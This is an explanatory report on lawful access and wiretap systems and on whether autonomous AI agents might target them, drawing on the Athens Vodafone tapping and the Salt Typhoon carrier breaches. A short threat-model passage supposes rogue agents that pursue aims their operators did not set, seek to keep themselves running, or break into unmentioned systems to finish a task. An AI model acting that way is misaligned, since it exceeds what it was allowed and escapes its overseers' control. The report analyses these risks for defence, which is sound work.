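# Lawful access systems as targets for autonomous AI agents

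## What is lawful access, and why ask about AI agents?

Lawful access is any legally authorised means by which a state obtains private communications or data. Examples include a wiretap on a suspect's phone, a police request to an email company for a customer's records, and a commercial tool that unlocks a seized handset. Nearly every state has some form of lawful access, and the equipment is mostly inside private companies' networks or on police computers, where outsiders can try to reach it. Some have succeeded. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used a Greek phone network's wiretap function to spy on the country's own government. In 2024, the press reported that Chinese state-backed hackers known as Salt Typhoon had got into systems that US carriers use to answer wiretap orders. AI systems that can carry out much of a hacking operation by themselves are a newer kind of possible intruder.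 It is an open question whether lawful access systems would be especially useful to them or to the people who direct them.

### Four kinds of lawful access

Lawful interception is a wiretap function built into a communications network for use under legal authority. The carrier runs it, and a police force or intelligence service receives the results. These include content (what people said or wrote) and metadata (records of who contacted whom, when and from where). *Lawful Interception (LI); Requirements of Law Enforcement Agencies* (2021), published by the European telecoms standards body ETSI, sets out what European police want from carriers, including failed call attempts and the location of a phone whether or not anyone is using it. Some US orders cover only metadata. A pen register collects it for a target's outgoing communications, and a trap-and-trace collects it for incoming ones.

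In the United States, the function exists because a statute requires it. Tapping a phone once meant finding the right copper wire, but digital networks made it much harder. The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA), which Congress passed in 1994, therefore requires carriers to be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and deliver them in real time, with as little disruption to the service as possible. The Act does not let police dictate the design of a carrier's equipment, and the metadata from a pen register must not reveal the subscriber's physical location beyond what the phone number indicates.

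CALEA applied at first to telephone companies. In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, to extend it to internet providers. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) did so. CALEA lets the FCC add a service that replaces a substantial part of local telephone service, if that is in the public interest. The FCC reasoned that broadband had replaced the phone line for connecting to the internet, and that internet telephony had replaced it for calls. The American Council on Education and others sued and lost, by two votes to one, in the D.C. Circuit's *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). The judges noted in passing that CALEA only ensures that networks are ready for wiretaps, and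 does not change the government's power to wiretap, which comes from a 1968 statute and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. CALEA still does not cover "information services", which include messaging software, so a company that runs a messaging app has no duty under CALEA to build in a tap.

Encryption limits what a tap yields. CALEA does not make a carrier decrypt a customer's messages unless the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the key. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 229 state and 296 federal wiretaps that encountered encryption, and officials failed to read the messages in 486 of those 525. These figures help explain the demand for exceptional access, a way into encrypted data that is designed in for authorities and closed to others. The keyholder would run it, and could be a company, a state agency or several parties each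 holding a piece of the key. Exceptional access would yield content, potentially that of every user of a service, and the safeguards would be a warrant and the secrecy of the key. It is still mostly a proposal for the large messaging apps. The European Commission has planned a "technology roadmap" on lawful access to encrypted data, with experts due to report by 2026. A commentator at CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, sympathised with police frustration but thought some of the Commission's proposals conflicted with core principles of computer security.

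Investigators can go to the device when the network cannot supply readable content. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to gain access, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker has not yet had the chance to fix. A forensic extraction tool is a commercial product that unlocks or copies data from a device the police have seized. Agencies build some of these tools and buy others. The tools can give investigators everything on the phone, including readable messages, photographs, contacts and location history. Warrants, the seller's licence terms and export controls are supposed to limit their use, but these bind the user without changing the code, so an exploit works equally well for anyone who has a copy. European reform does not cover the most sensitive tools. The *Concluding report of the High-Level Group* (2024), from the High-Level Group on access to data for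 effective law enforcement, makes recommendations on police work and commercial tools used for judicial purposes, and leaves national security to the member states.

Data requests are the least technical kind of lawful access. Email providers, social networks and phone companies hold account details, login records, locations and often stored messages. When police ask for this data, the company's staff check the request and send the data. US police normally need a warrant for the content of messages but can get basic subscriber details with less. An emergency data request, meant for threats to life, needs no court order, and the company decides whether to comply. The safeguard is an employee's quick judgement that the person asking is a police officer and that the emergency is real.

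### The path of an ordinary wiretap

About half of US wiretap applications name drugs as the most serious offence, so a federal drug investigation is a fair example.

Authorisation happens outside the phone network. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorization for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, a senior Justice Department official must approve the application before investigators swear to it in writing and submit it to a judge. The U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications* lets the judge grant the order only after finding probable cause that someone is committing a listed offence and that the tap will pick up communications about it. The judge must also find that normal methods have failed, look unlikely to work or are too dangerous. The order specifies the line, the offence and, if known, the person. It lasts at most thirty days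 unless the judge extends it, and investigators must minimise what they intercept beyond its terms. The judge seals the papers. In an emergency, a specially designated officer can start listening first and apply within 48 hours.

Control passes from the court to the carrier once the carrier receives the order. CALEA allows a tap to be activated inside the carrier's premises only with lawful authority and "the affirmative intervention" of a carrier employee, so the police cannot switch it on by themselves. The FCC's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations require each carrier to appoint a senior employee to be responsible for intercepts, give the police a contact they can reach at any hour, and file its procedures with the FCC. A carrier can also pay an outside firm, known as a trusted third party, to do the work. According to the FCC, such firms may enter a carrier's network to carry out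 intercepts and pass the results to the police. CALEA binds the carrier but not the firm, which does not have to register.

*Lawful Interception requirements* (2024), from the mobile standards body 3GPP, describes in general terms the common pattern that mobile networks follow to deliver intercepted communications. An administration function loads the target's identifier, such as a phone number, into the network. Whenever that identifier appears, an interception point copies the traffic. A mediation function puts the copy into an agreed format and sends it to a police monitoring facility. This repeats with each call or message until the warrant expires and the carrier removes the target. Under US rules, telephone carriers must pass on metadata within eight seconds at least 95% of the time.

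American and European logging requirements differ. The US rules call for the carrier employee in charge of each interception to sign a certification that gives the employee's name, the number tapped, the start time, the officer who presented the order, the person who signed the order and the type of surveillance. The employee may complete it "within a reasonable period" after the tap begins. The rules also cover unauthorised taps, but an employee can only certify a tap that he or she knows about. ETSI's requirements go further and call for a full record of any activation, including one caused by faulty or unauthorised input, in a tamper-proof form that only named staff can open. Not every country adopts every ETSI requirement, and a requirement doesn't prove that a given carrier keeps such a log or that anyone reads it.

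When the tap ends, the recordings go to the judge under seal, and the people named in the order should receive notice within ninety days unless the judge postpones it. If a carrier discovers that outsiders have compromised an interception, the FCC's rules require it to tell the affected police agencies within a reasonable time, but don't require it to tell the person whose communications were being intercepted.

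Wiretaps of this sort are fairly uncommon. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted 1,735 authorisations in 2025, down from 4,148 in 2015. The average tap ran for 47 days and cost about $93,000, and the busiest intercepted more than 315,000 messages in 98 days. U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) excludes foreign-intelligence surveillance, so its count understates the total by an unknown amount.

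### The attraction for intruders

The number of taps is a poor guide to what someone could do with the equipment, because police cannot know in advance whose calls they will need, so the function has to work for any subscriber. Tuccille (2024), in *Chinese Hackers Used U.S. Government-Mandated Wiretap Systems*, an opinion piece against such mandates, quotes the security researcher Nicholas Weaver on how the function spreads beyond the United States. Weaver argued in 2015 that any phone switch sold there must be able to tap many calls efficiently, and that the US market is so large that manufacturers put the capability into virtually every switch they sell anywhere. He inferred this from the economics of the industry and cited no survey in the passage, and the feature may go unused in some switches. Still, his argument gives a reason to expect the capability in countries that never legislated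 for it. Tuccille also cites a 2019 working group of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which was open to further discussion of police access to data stored on phones but warned that weakening communications in transit would create "a massive target" for criminals and foreign spies.

These systems are also deliberately hidden. 3GPP requires that interception be undetectable by the target, other users, unauthorised staff, other police agencies, other carriers and other countries. The same rule applies to automated and AI-based processes in the network unless they are authorised. This secrecy makes sense as a safeguard against suspects who have a contact at the phone company. But it also means that very few people can notice a tap that no court ordered, and a carrier that uses AI to watch its network for odd behaviour may have had to keep that AI away from the interception systems.

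A carrier that conducts wiretaps also has to keep some record of whom it is tapping, and ETSI's requirements single out for protection the information on "which and how many" people are or were under interception. A spy service that obtained this record could learn which of its agents the other side had found, and a drug trafficker could learn that his phone was tapped and replace it. After the first reports about Salt Typhoon, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had long opposed CALEA's extension to the internet, remarked that China's government might now know more than Americans did about whom the US government was watching. EFF was writing within days of the news, when nobody outside the investigation knew how much the hackers had taken, so its remark is better read as a point about what such systems contain than as a finding about the breach.

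The four kinds of lawful access would attract a thief for different reasons. A master key to a messaging service would have enormous reach but would not reveal who was under investigation. A company's queue of police requests does reveal that, but only for that company's customers. A stolen exploit doesn't reveal who is under investigation, and it works only on devices that still have the flaw.

### Agents and threat models

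Security engineers usually begin with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they would target. For lawful access, the familiar threats are foreign spies, criminals and corrupt insiders. An AI agent, an AI system that plans and carries out many steps using software tools with little supervision, could fit into this model in two ways.

A directed agent carries out an operation that a person ordered. It pursues that person's aims, so what a spy service wanted from carriers before it had agents is a good guide to what it will use agents to get. Agents change how many networks the attacker can try at once, how fast it can work, and how much skilled labour it needs. A rogue agent pursues aims that its operator did not set, either because training instilled them or because someone lost control of it. The history of espionage is a weaker guide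 to what a rogue agent would seek. An agent trying to keep itself running would presumably need computing power and money, which recorded phone calls are unlikely to provide, although it might care a good deal about what investigators knew about it. Some cases fall between the definitions, such as an agent that chooses on its own to break into a system nobody mentioned in order to finish a task its operator gave it.

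For both sorts of agent, the first question is whether lawful access systems are worth more to the agent than other targets, such as cloud accounts, company mailboxes or banks. Showing that wiretap systems are valuable does not settle this, because some other valuable things are easier to steal. The second question is whether these systems add to the risk, compared with the same networks and phones without them. An intruder who already controls a carrier's ordinary equipment may be able to copy calls without touching the wiretap function, in which case the function adds little risk. But the list of people under surveillance exists only because of the surveillance, so its theft is an added risk.

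## How was a telephone network's own wiretap function turned on the Greek government?

In March 2005 the head of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile carrier, told the government that somebody had been tapping the phones of about 100 of his customers, including the prime minister. The intruders had installed software on the company's exchanges, the computers that connect calls, and used it to switch on the wiretap function that the manufacturer, Ericsson, had built in for the police.

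Much of what the public knows about the method comes from *The Athens Affair* (2007), by the computer scientists Prevelakis and Spinellis. They read hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee, obtained through a freedom of information request, and interviewed experts and people connected with the case. *The Athens Affair* explains in detail how the taps worked but does not establish who was behind them.

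### The taps

The targets included Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis and his wife; the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice; the mayor of Athens; and Greece's European commissioner. The intruders also tapped senior civil servants, navy staff, peace activists, journalists and a Greek-American employee of the US embassy. Nobody has found any recordings, so it is unclear how many calls were recorded or listened to.

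Preparations began in June 2004, when someone registered the first of fourteen prepaid mobile phones, which investigators later called the shadow phones. In early August the intruders installed their software on three exchanges. They loaded the first numbers to tap between 9 and 11 August, and the Athens Olympics opened on 13 August. They added a fourth exchange in late October but used it only for tests. When a minister made the affair public in February 2006, he dated the tapping to June 2004, which fits the registration of the phones better than the installation of the software.

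Whenever a tapped phone made or received a call, the exchange sent a copy of the conversation to one of the shadow phones, much as it would have sent one to the police in a lawful tap. The shadow phones also received text messages with the caller's location and other details. Mobile networks encrypt a call between the handset and the nearest base station, but the call crossed the core of Vodafone's network unencrypted, so the intruders could listen to the calls they wanted from a handful of exchanges.

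### The missing audit system

Ericsson supplied lawful interception in two parts. Software inside the exchange copied a target's calls, and a separate, optional management system let the carrier's staff enter each court order and start the tap. The management system listed the taps that staff had requested, and the exchange listed the taps that were running. An audit could compare the two lists to find running taps that nobody had requested, which were a good sign of an intruder.

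Vodafone had not bought the interception option, but an upgrade of its exchanges in early 2003 included the copying software, as Ericsson noted in an accompanying letter. The exchanges could therefore tap calls, but without the management system Vodafone had no record of authorised taps to check them against.

It is less clear that the full system would have caught these intruders. Prevelakis and Spinellis write that it would have entered every tapped number in an official register on the exchange, which an audit could check. But the intruders' software kept its numbers in memory that the rest of the exchange had no record of, and it hid from several other routine checks, so the intruders might have got round the register too. In one respect Vodafone's position was simpler than that of a carrier with the full system, because it ran no lawful taps and any activity in the interception software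 would have been suspicious if anyone had looked.

Greece was not ready to use the function either. The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) reports that Greek law did not yet provide for taps of this kind. A decree setting out the procedures took effect on 10 March 2005, coincidentally the day Vodafone told the government about the intrusion, and the company ordered the missing software that October. This situation is what one would expect if, as Weaver argues, the function ends up in nearly every switch, although Ericsson may have had other reasons for including the software in the upgrade.

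### Discovery and lost evidence

The intruders gave themselves away by accident on 24 January 2005, when they updated their software on the fourth exchange and the update blocked some text messages from another carrier. The exchange automatically generated a failure report. Vodafone thought the fault odd but fairly harmless and asked Ericsson to look into it.

Exchanges of this type regularly save a copy of their programs and data, mainly so that engineers can recover from a crash. Ericsson's investigators searched these copies and found two areas that held the tapped numbers. They then found the intruders' programs, which they reconstructed as the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code. Older copies helped them establish when the taps had been running and who had called whom, but not what anyone had said.

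Prevelakis and Spinellis think the two companies had everything they needed to find the intrusion much earlier. For example, a statistical analysis of call records might have shown that calls to the shadow phones coincided with calls on the tapped ones. Phone companies already ran similar analyses for marketing. In *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007), Bellovin's first lesson from the case was about logging and process. He meant it for everyone who designs or runs a system, because the logs in question were not necessarily kept for security.

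Ericsson told Vodafone about the software on 4 March. Vodafone's technicians isolated it on 7 March, and the next day the chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered them to remove it. He later said that the company "had to react immediately". But he gave the order before he told the government, so the police could not leave the taps running while they located the shadow phones. Prevelakis and Spinellis say that the deactivation almost certainly alerted the intruders. But in their timeline, the shadow phones made no calls from 4 March onward, three days before the technicians isolated the software. Someone may have warned the intruders as soon as Ericsson reported its findings, or the timing may be a coincidence.

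More evidence disappeared over the following months. In July 2005 Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers that gave access to the exchanges' management system. The upgrade wiped the access logs, and the company had kept no backups, contrary to its own policy. Vodafone also destroyed the visitors' books for the exchange where the failed update had taken place, because their six-month retention period had run out. The exchanges' own logs had lasted only five days because they shared limited disk space with billing data. The police could have seized the equipment but relied mostly on interviews and on what Vodafone chose to give them, apparently because they worried about disrupting the phone network.

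In December 2006 ADAE, the Greek authority for communications privacy, fined Vodafone €76 million, and the telecoms regulator added €19 million the following year. Prevelakis and Spinellis thought that making a scapegoat of the carrier when the culprits are unlikely to be found encourages other carriers to keep quiet about intrusions.

### The death of Costas Tsalikidis

On 9 March 2005, the day after Koronias gave his order, the family of Costas Tsalikidis found him dead in his Athens apartment. He was 38 and in charge of network planning at Vodafone, where his duties included accepting new exchange software from Ericsson. The authorities treated his death as suicide. Prosecutors closed the case in 2006 after finding no sign of a crime against him, but they accepted that his death was causally linked to the wiretapping.

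His family did not accept the finding and hired two forensic experts, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017). One called the autopsy "grossly inadequate" and thought murder a serious possibility. The other thought the evidence could not settle the matter. The authorities reopened the case and exhumed the body in 2012. Three coroners then examined the findings. Two reported that the cause of death remained unclear, and the third gave no opinion on it. Prosecutors closed the case again in 2014.

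The European Court of Human Rights' *Inadequate investigation into the death of a phone operator employee* (2017) then announced a unanimous ruling for the family that Greece had breached its duty to investigate. The judges did not decide how Tsalikidis died. A Greek prosecutor later filed murder charges against persons unknown. iNFOnews' *Greek phone executive’s death in wiretap case ruled murder* reported the charges, but its headline overstates the story. The charges started a search for a killer without establishing that Tsalikidis was murdered.

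Tsalikidis's role in the affair, if any, is equally uncertain. Some people have suggested that he helped the intruders, and others that he discovered them. His fiancée testified that about a month before his death he told her it was "a matter of life and death" for him to leave the company. That suggests he knew something was badly wrong, but it fits either theory. The Strasbourg judgment noted that nobody had established his involvement.

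### The suspects

A former senior Greek official told The Intercept that the highest levels of the Greek government suspected the United States from the start. Schneier's *Entries Tagged "Greece"* relayed a July 2006 Guardian report that ADAE had accused five senior Vodafone technicians of installing the software. A year later, Prevelakis and Spinellis found no conclusive evidence that anyone inside the company had helped. They neither endorsed nor rejected a commercial theory, described in an article published alongside theirs, that a company with large state contracts wanted to know whether the new government would honour them.

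The case against the United States rests on better evidence, most of it from the shadow phones. According to a Greek prosecutor's report that The Intercept obtained, investigators traced four of the phones to a shop in Piraeus, the port of Athens, that sold them in June 2004. Someone later moved the SIM card from one of them into a phone registered to the US embassy. Investigators also traced more than 40 calls to and from the embassy.

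In February 2015 a Greek investigator issued an arrest warrant for William Basil, a former US embassy employee, on a charge of espionage. He allegedly bought four phones, three of which were used in the tapping, according to Greek Reporter's *Warrant Issued for Former US Embassy Employee on Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2015). The Intercept identified Basil as a CIA officer. Relatives told its reporter that he could not have done it, and he did not respond to interview requests. A prosecutor later proposed that he stand trial, according to Statewatch's *GREECE*. All of this remains accusation, and iNFOnews reported after the Strasbourg ruling that no investigation had named anyone responsible.

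The Intercept went further, citing an unnamed former senior US intelligence official. The official said that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, had installed the taps with the Greek government's approval to protect the Olympics from terrorists. According to the official, the agency turned the taps off after the Games, then secretly turned them back on. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden support part of this account. They record that NSA hackers carried out operations against Greek communications providers while preparing for the Games, so the agency probably had some access to Greek networks in 2004. Only the anonymous official connects that access to the taps on the government. The NSA and the CIA declined to comment.

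Some American connection therefore seems more likely than not, mainly because of the SIM card and the calls. No one has proved who ordered the taps or whether Greek officials had agreed to an earlier version of them.

### Was Athens a one-off?

Ericsson checked its equipment in other countries and, according to a Vodafone spokesman in 2006, found the same software nowhere else. That is somewhat reassuring about that software on Ericsson's exchanges, but little can be inferred from it about lawful interception in general. Other evidence suggests that spies were interested in much more than Greece.

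The most direct evidence is a 2012 NSA presentation, also from the Snowden archive, titled "Exploiting Foreign Lawful Intercept Roundtable". The Intercept reports that it listed Mexico, Indonesia and Egypt among the countries of interest and covered several methods of gaining access. The agency had about 60 "fingerprints", ways of identifying data from companies and industry groups that develop interception systems, including Ericsson, Nokia, Motorola and Siemens. So at least one intelligence service treated other countries' wiretap systems as a regular target, although The Intercept doesn't report how often it succeeded.

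Insiders can abuse these systems too. In 2006, Italian magistrates uncovered an illegal surveillance programme and implicated a former head of security at Telecom Italia, through whom authorised wiretap requests had passed.

Security researchers had expected this kind of trouble. Spinellis's *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* noted that two of them, Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, saw the Athens case as evidence that interception functions built into a network become attractive targets. One case is weak support for such a general claim, but later reviews of other equipment strengthened it.

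In *Can They Hear Me Now?* (2009), Micah Sherr, Blaze and colleagues examined the US standard for delivering intercepted calls to the police and found design weaknesses that could let the target of a tap make its results incomplete or unreliable. That threatens police evidence rather than the public's privacy, which was the danger in Athens. *Exploiting Lawful Intercept to Wiretap the Internet* (2010), by the IBM researcher Tom Cross, is closer to the Athens case. Cross studied an interception design that Cisco had published for its internet routers, and found weaknesses that could let an unauthorised person set up a tap without the carrier noticing. Both papers described possible attacks, and neither reported a real intrusion. Cross could study Cisco's design because it was public. Less public designs are harder to examine, so it is hard to know whether they are better or worse.

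Governments can test equipment that academics never see. Citing a former NSA official, Susan Landau, a computer scientist who writes on surveillance policy, reported that the NSA tested CALEA-compliant phone switches before the Defense Department used them and found security problems in every switch submitted. Without the test results, outsiders cannot judge how serious the problems were or whether the manufacturers fixed them. Still, manufacturers had submitted these switches for military use, so they were presumably among the more carefully built.

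This and the later intrusions into US carriers make it hard to regard Athens as a freak event. Vodafone's particular gap may well have been unusual, since it had a working wiretap function but no system to manage it.

### Skill and inside knowledge

The Athens intruders needed skills that very few people had in 2004. Their software altered 29 of the about 1,760 parts of the exchange's program while the exchange kept connecting calls. It also had to stay hidden from Vodafone's and Ericsson's engineers. Prevelakis and Spinellis knew of no earlier case of self-concealing software of this type being found on a special-purpose machine such as a phone exchange.

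Few programmers in most countries could write code for these exchanges, but Athens had many. A local company, Intracom Telecom, had done much of Ericsson's development work on the exchanges for fifteen years, so many of its current and former staff had the knowledge. One of the four exchanges stood on Intracom's main site. This widens the field of suspects but doesn't implicate anyone in particular, and a foreign intelligence service could have hired or trained its own experts.

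Besides knowing the code, the intruders may have needed physical access or inside help. The Register (2007) judged that they probably had physical access to control terminals at several exchanges. Prevelakis and Spinellis thought they could have worked remotely, but said that help from inside Vodafone would have made the early stages much easier. The former official who spoke to The Intercept estimated that about 70 percent of NSA operations depend on human help. Michael Hayden, who ran the agency at the time, said that signals intelligence is sometimes impossible without the physical access that human agents provide.

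The built-in function reduced the intruders' work, because they had to activate and hide a call-copying system instead of writing one. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because people who could rewrite the software of a running exchange might have been able to build their own. The intruders also gained nothing from the list of people under investigation, one of the main attractions of a wiretap system, because Vodafone had no lawful taps to list.

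AI systems might now supply this kind of expertise for less money. But the Athens operation also needed people to buy phones, register them and top up their credit, and these errands left most of the evidence about who was responsible. Investigators couldn't trace the 6,500 lines of code to anyone, but ten years later they named a suspect after tracing the phones to a shop in Piraeus.

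## What did Salt Typhoon and the FBI breaches of 2026 expose?

The Athens intruders tapped about 100 phones at one carrier. Nearly twenty years later, the hackers known as Salt Typhoon got into at least nine American carriers, copied a vast number of call records and listened in on some political figures. They also reached systems that carriers use to fulfill wiretap orders. Anonymous officials say the hackers obtained a nearly complete list of the phone numbers that the Justice Department was tapping. In February 2026 the FBI noticed intruders in a network where it kept the results of its surveillance, and two more breaches of FBI data became known that autumn.

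### Carriers, countries and people

The fullest official account of the campaign is *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (August 2025), a joint advisory from 23 agencies in 13 countries, including the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It dates the hacking to 2021 or earlier and links it to at least three Chinese companies that supply China's army and its Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. The agencies avoid the name Salt Typhoon, which comes from the security industry. They warn that the activity they describe only partly overlaps with what the industry reports under that name, so the advisory's findings may not apply to every American carrier. Chinese officials have called the accusations disinformation, according to Pakistan Today's *US adds 9th telcom to list of companies hacked*.

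The American carriers needed outside help to find the hackers. In November 2024, more than a dozen US and industry officials told The New York Times anonymously that the hackers had been inside the largest carriers for more than a year. They said the companies might still not have known if Microsoft's researchers had not spotted anomalies (*Emerging details of Chinese hack leave US officials increasingly concerned*, as the article was titled in West Hawaii Today). The FBI began investigating in late spring 2024, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The public first heard about the wiretap systems in early October, from the Wall Street Journal article *U.S. Wiretap Systems Targeted in China-Linked Hack* (Krouse, Volz and colleagues, 2024). The hackers then pulled back, making it harder for investigators to work out what they had done.

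Estimates of the number of victims differ, partly because some count confirmed intrusions and others count likely ones. In late December 2024 the White House added a ninth US carrier to its list. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, still gives "at least nine" and names Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The Washington Post's *Top senator calls Salt Typhoon ‘the worst telecom hack’* (2024) put the figure at more than a dozen, and Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reported an estimate of up to 80 phone and internet companies. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) refers to hundreds of companies, including Charter, Windstream and Viasat. The joint advisory mentions activity in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. According to officials quoted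 in The New York Times' *‘Unrestrained’ Chinese cyberattackers may have stolen data from almost every American* (2025), the hackers targeted more than 80 countries, though they may not have got into a carrier in each one.

The number of people who lost data is even harder to determine. On 13 November 2024, the FBI and CISA reported the loss of customers' call records, the private communications of "a limited number of individuals" mostly involved in government or politics, and some information that US police had requested under court orders. Fortune (2024) reported that the call records showed whom people had called or texted, and when. They covered over a million users, mostly in the Washington area, according to *2024 global telecommunications hack*, a Wikipedia article. By September 2025, officials thought the hackers might have taken information from nearly every American. Cynthia Kaiser,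 who had overseen FBI investigations into the hacking, told The New York Times that she couldn't imagine anyone had been spared. She inferred this from the breadth of the campaign, so "over a million" is the better figure for users whose records the hackers are known to have taken.

Far fewer people lost the content of their calls and messages. The Washington Post reported in November 2024 that investigators had identified fewer than 150 victims. That number is much too small to include everyone whose call records were taken, so it probably refers to people whom the hackers singled out. They included Donald Trump and JD Vance, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). Anne Neuberger, then a White House cybersecurity official, said the hackers could "record phone calls at will", which leaves open how often they did. Officials said the hackers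 did not get into WhatsApp or Signal, and that messages within Apple's own network were also safe.

### Are the hackers still inside?

In December 2024, officials could not say when the carriers would get the hackers out of their networks. AT&T and Verizon have since said they contained the threat and that assessments by the security company Mandiant confirm it. They refuse to release the assessments, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Seeks Digital Forensics Expert’s Assessments of AT&T and Verizon Network Security*. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, then asked Mandiant for them, but it declined on the two carriers' instructions, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports* (2026). Cantwell thinks the refusal raises serious questions about whether customers are still at risk. But a carrier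 that had removed the hackers might also hesitate to give politicians a detailed description of its defences.

Others with inside information are doubtful. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in December 2025 that intelligence agencies were giving him conflicting assessments, and added, "I believe they're still inside" (Washington Examiner, *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack 'still inside' government*, 2025). A press release from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee, *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*, notes that the FCC conceded in autumn 2025 that vulnerabilities "are still being exploited", in the same ruling that withdrew the security rules it had adopted after the hack. That shows somebody is still exploiting the weaknesses, though not necessarily the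 same hackers.

Outside lawyers told security staff at two major US operators not to search for signs of Salt Typhoon, according to an anonymous source in Nextgov/FCW's *US agencies assessed Chinese telecom hackers likely hit data center* (2025). The source did not name the operators. If the story is true, a statement from either operator that it has found no hackers is weak evidence that there were none.

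After months of searching for suspicious activity in 2024, T-Mobile's head of cybersecurity and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and physically cut the cable of a compromised machine. SC Media credits early detection with preventing a wider breach.

Few removals are likely to be so simple. The joint advisory warns that these hackers keep several ways back into a network and watch administrators' accounts for signs that they have been discovered. They also use trusted connections to move between networks, so a carrier that has removed them may still be exposed through a connected carrier that has not. In August 2026 a bipartisan House report found that three Chinese state carriers, which the US had supposedly pushed out, still had equipment and network links in the country. According to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report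 says*, the report connects these footholds with Salt Typhoon.

As of late 2026, no public evidence shows that the hackers have left every carrier, or that they remain in any particular one. Warner sees classified assessments, and the carriers have published nothing that contradicts him, so it seems more likely than not that the hackers still have access to at least one carrier.

### Did they use the wiretap backdoor?

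Critics of CALEA, the 1994 law that requires carriers to build in wiretap capability, saw the affair as proof that they had been right. The privacy group EPIC's *FCC Signals Possible Update to Wiretap Regulations in Light of Massive Breach* (2024) says it is "widely believed" that the hackers succeeded by exploiting what CALEA requires of carriers. This could mean that the hackers entered the networks through the interception systems, that they reached those systems after getting in another way, or that they stole the lists of people under surveillance. The strength of the evidence varies considerably among these claims.

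There is little evidence that the hackers entered through the interception systems. The Wall Street Journal wrote only that they were "potentially accessing" information from them. In Schneier (2024), *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*, the security writer Bruce Schneier took the article's first line to imply an attack on one of the companies that stand between the government and the carriers. Such companies do exist, but he based this inference on one sentence, three days after the story broke, and later accounts suggest other ways in. According to the joint advisory, the hackers had "considerable success" with publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses in network equipment, and investigators had seen no zero-day exploits. Officials also told The New York Times that parts of the carriers' systems lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof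 of identity besides a password.

In Gallagher's article, two former officials rejected another theory, that the hackers broke in through SS7, an old protocol that phone networks use to communicate with one another. One of them said the hackers had used SS7 for some early reconnaissance. SS7 was among the weaknesses described in a report that CISA commissioned in 2022 and withheld from the public for four years. The report found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks. Senator Ron Wyden argues that if CISA had published it at once, Congress could have imposed security standards in time to prevent the hack. Nobody can test that claim, but the report supports the view that the networks were easy to enter with or without a wiretap function.

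The hackers may still have entered through interception equipment at some carriers, but nobody has produced evidence that they did. The advisory calls their entry routes "a critical information gap", and officials think they used different routes at different companies, according to The Record.

There is much better evidence that the hackers got in elsewhere before reaching the interception systems. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* says investigators concluded this in 2024, and the outlet had earlier put the number of carriers at "several". The statement from the FBI and CISA is vaguer. It says the hackers copied information that police had requested under court orders, but a carrier might keep some of that information in its legal department's files, away from the wiretapping equipment.

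The government officials whom people sometimes cite against this second claim disputed how much the hackers cared about the wiretap systems, but did not deny that the hackers had gone after them. In December 2024 a senior FBI official said that the hackers had "much broader" aims than those systems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). The Record adds that officials called earlier reports of a focus on the systems incorrect. But the same officials described the systems as "one of several targets".

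The hackers probably took the lists of targets, but the evidence for this comes from anonymous sources. Officials told The New York Times that the hackers had obtained a nearly complete list of the phone numbers that the Justice Department monitored through lawful interception. They did not believe that the hackers had listened to those calls. The public statement from the FBI and CISA is consistent with this account, but the agencies did not mention a list in it.

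It is not certain that the list was "nearly complete". Each carrier has records only of its own taps, so a complete list would require access to the interception records of most of the large carriers, or to a place where records from several carriers are combined. The first is plausible, since AT&T and Verizon were among the victims. The list may also have left out foreign-intelligence surveillance, which the US runs under a separate law from criminal wiretaps. SecurityWeek's *China’s Salt Typhoon Hacked AT&T, Verizon* notes that the Journal's sources did not know whether the hackers had reached the systems used for that surveillance.

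None of this settles whether the hackers used the wiretap function to listen to Trump, Vance and the others. They may not have needed it, because many ordinary routers can copy the traffic that passes through them, mainly so that engineers can diagnose faults. According to the joint advisory, the hackers used this feature. The wiretap function may therefore have added little to the risk of eavesdropping in this case, and the main harm it did may have been the loss of the target list. In Athens, by contrast, the intruders depended on the wiretap function, and there was no list for them to steal.

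### The FBI's surveillance records

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal log entries on one of its own networks. AP (2026) obtained the bureau's notice to Congress. The affected system was unclassified but held personal information about people under investigation and "returns from legal process", including metadata from pen registers and trap-and-traces. According to the notice, the intruders used sophisticated techniques and a commercial internet vendor's infrastructure to get past the FBI's security controls.

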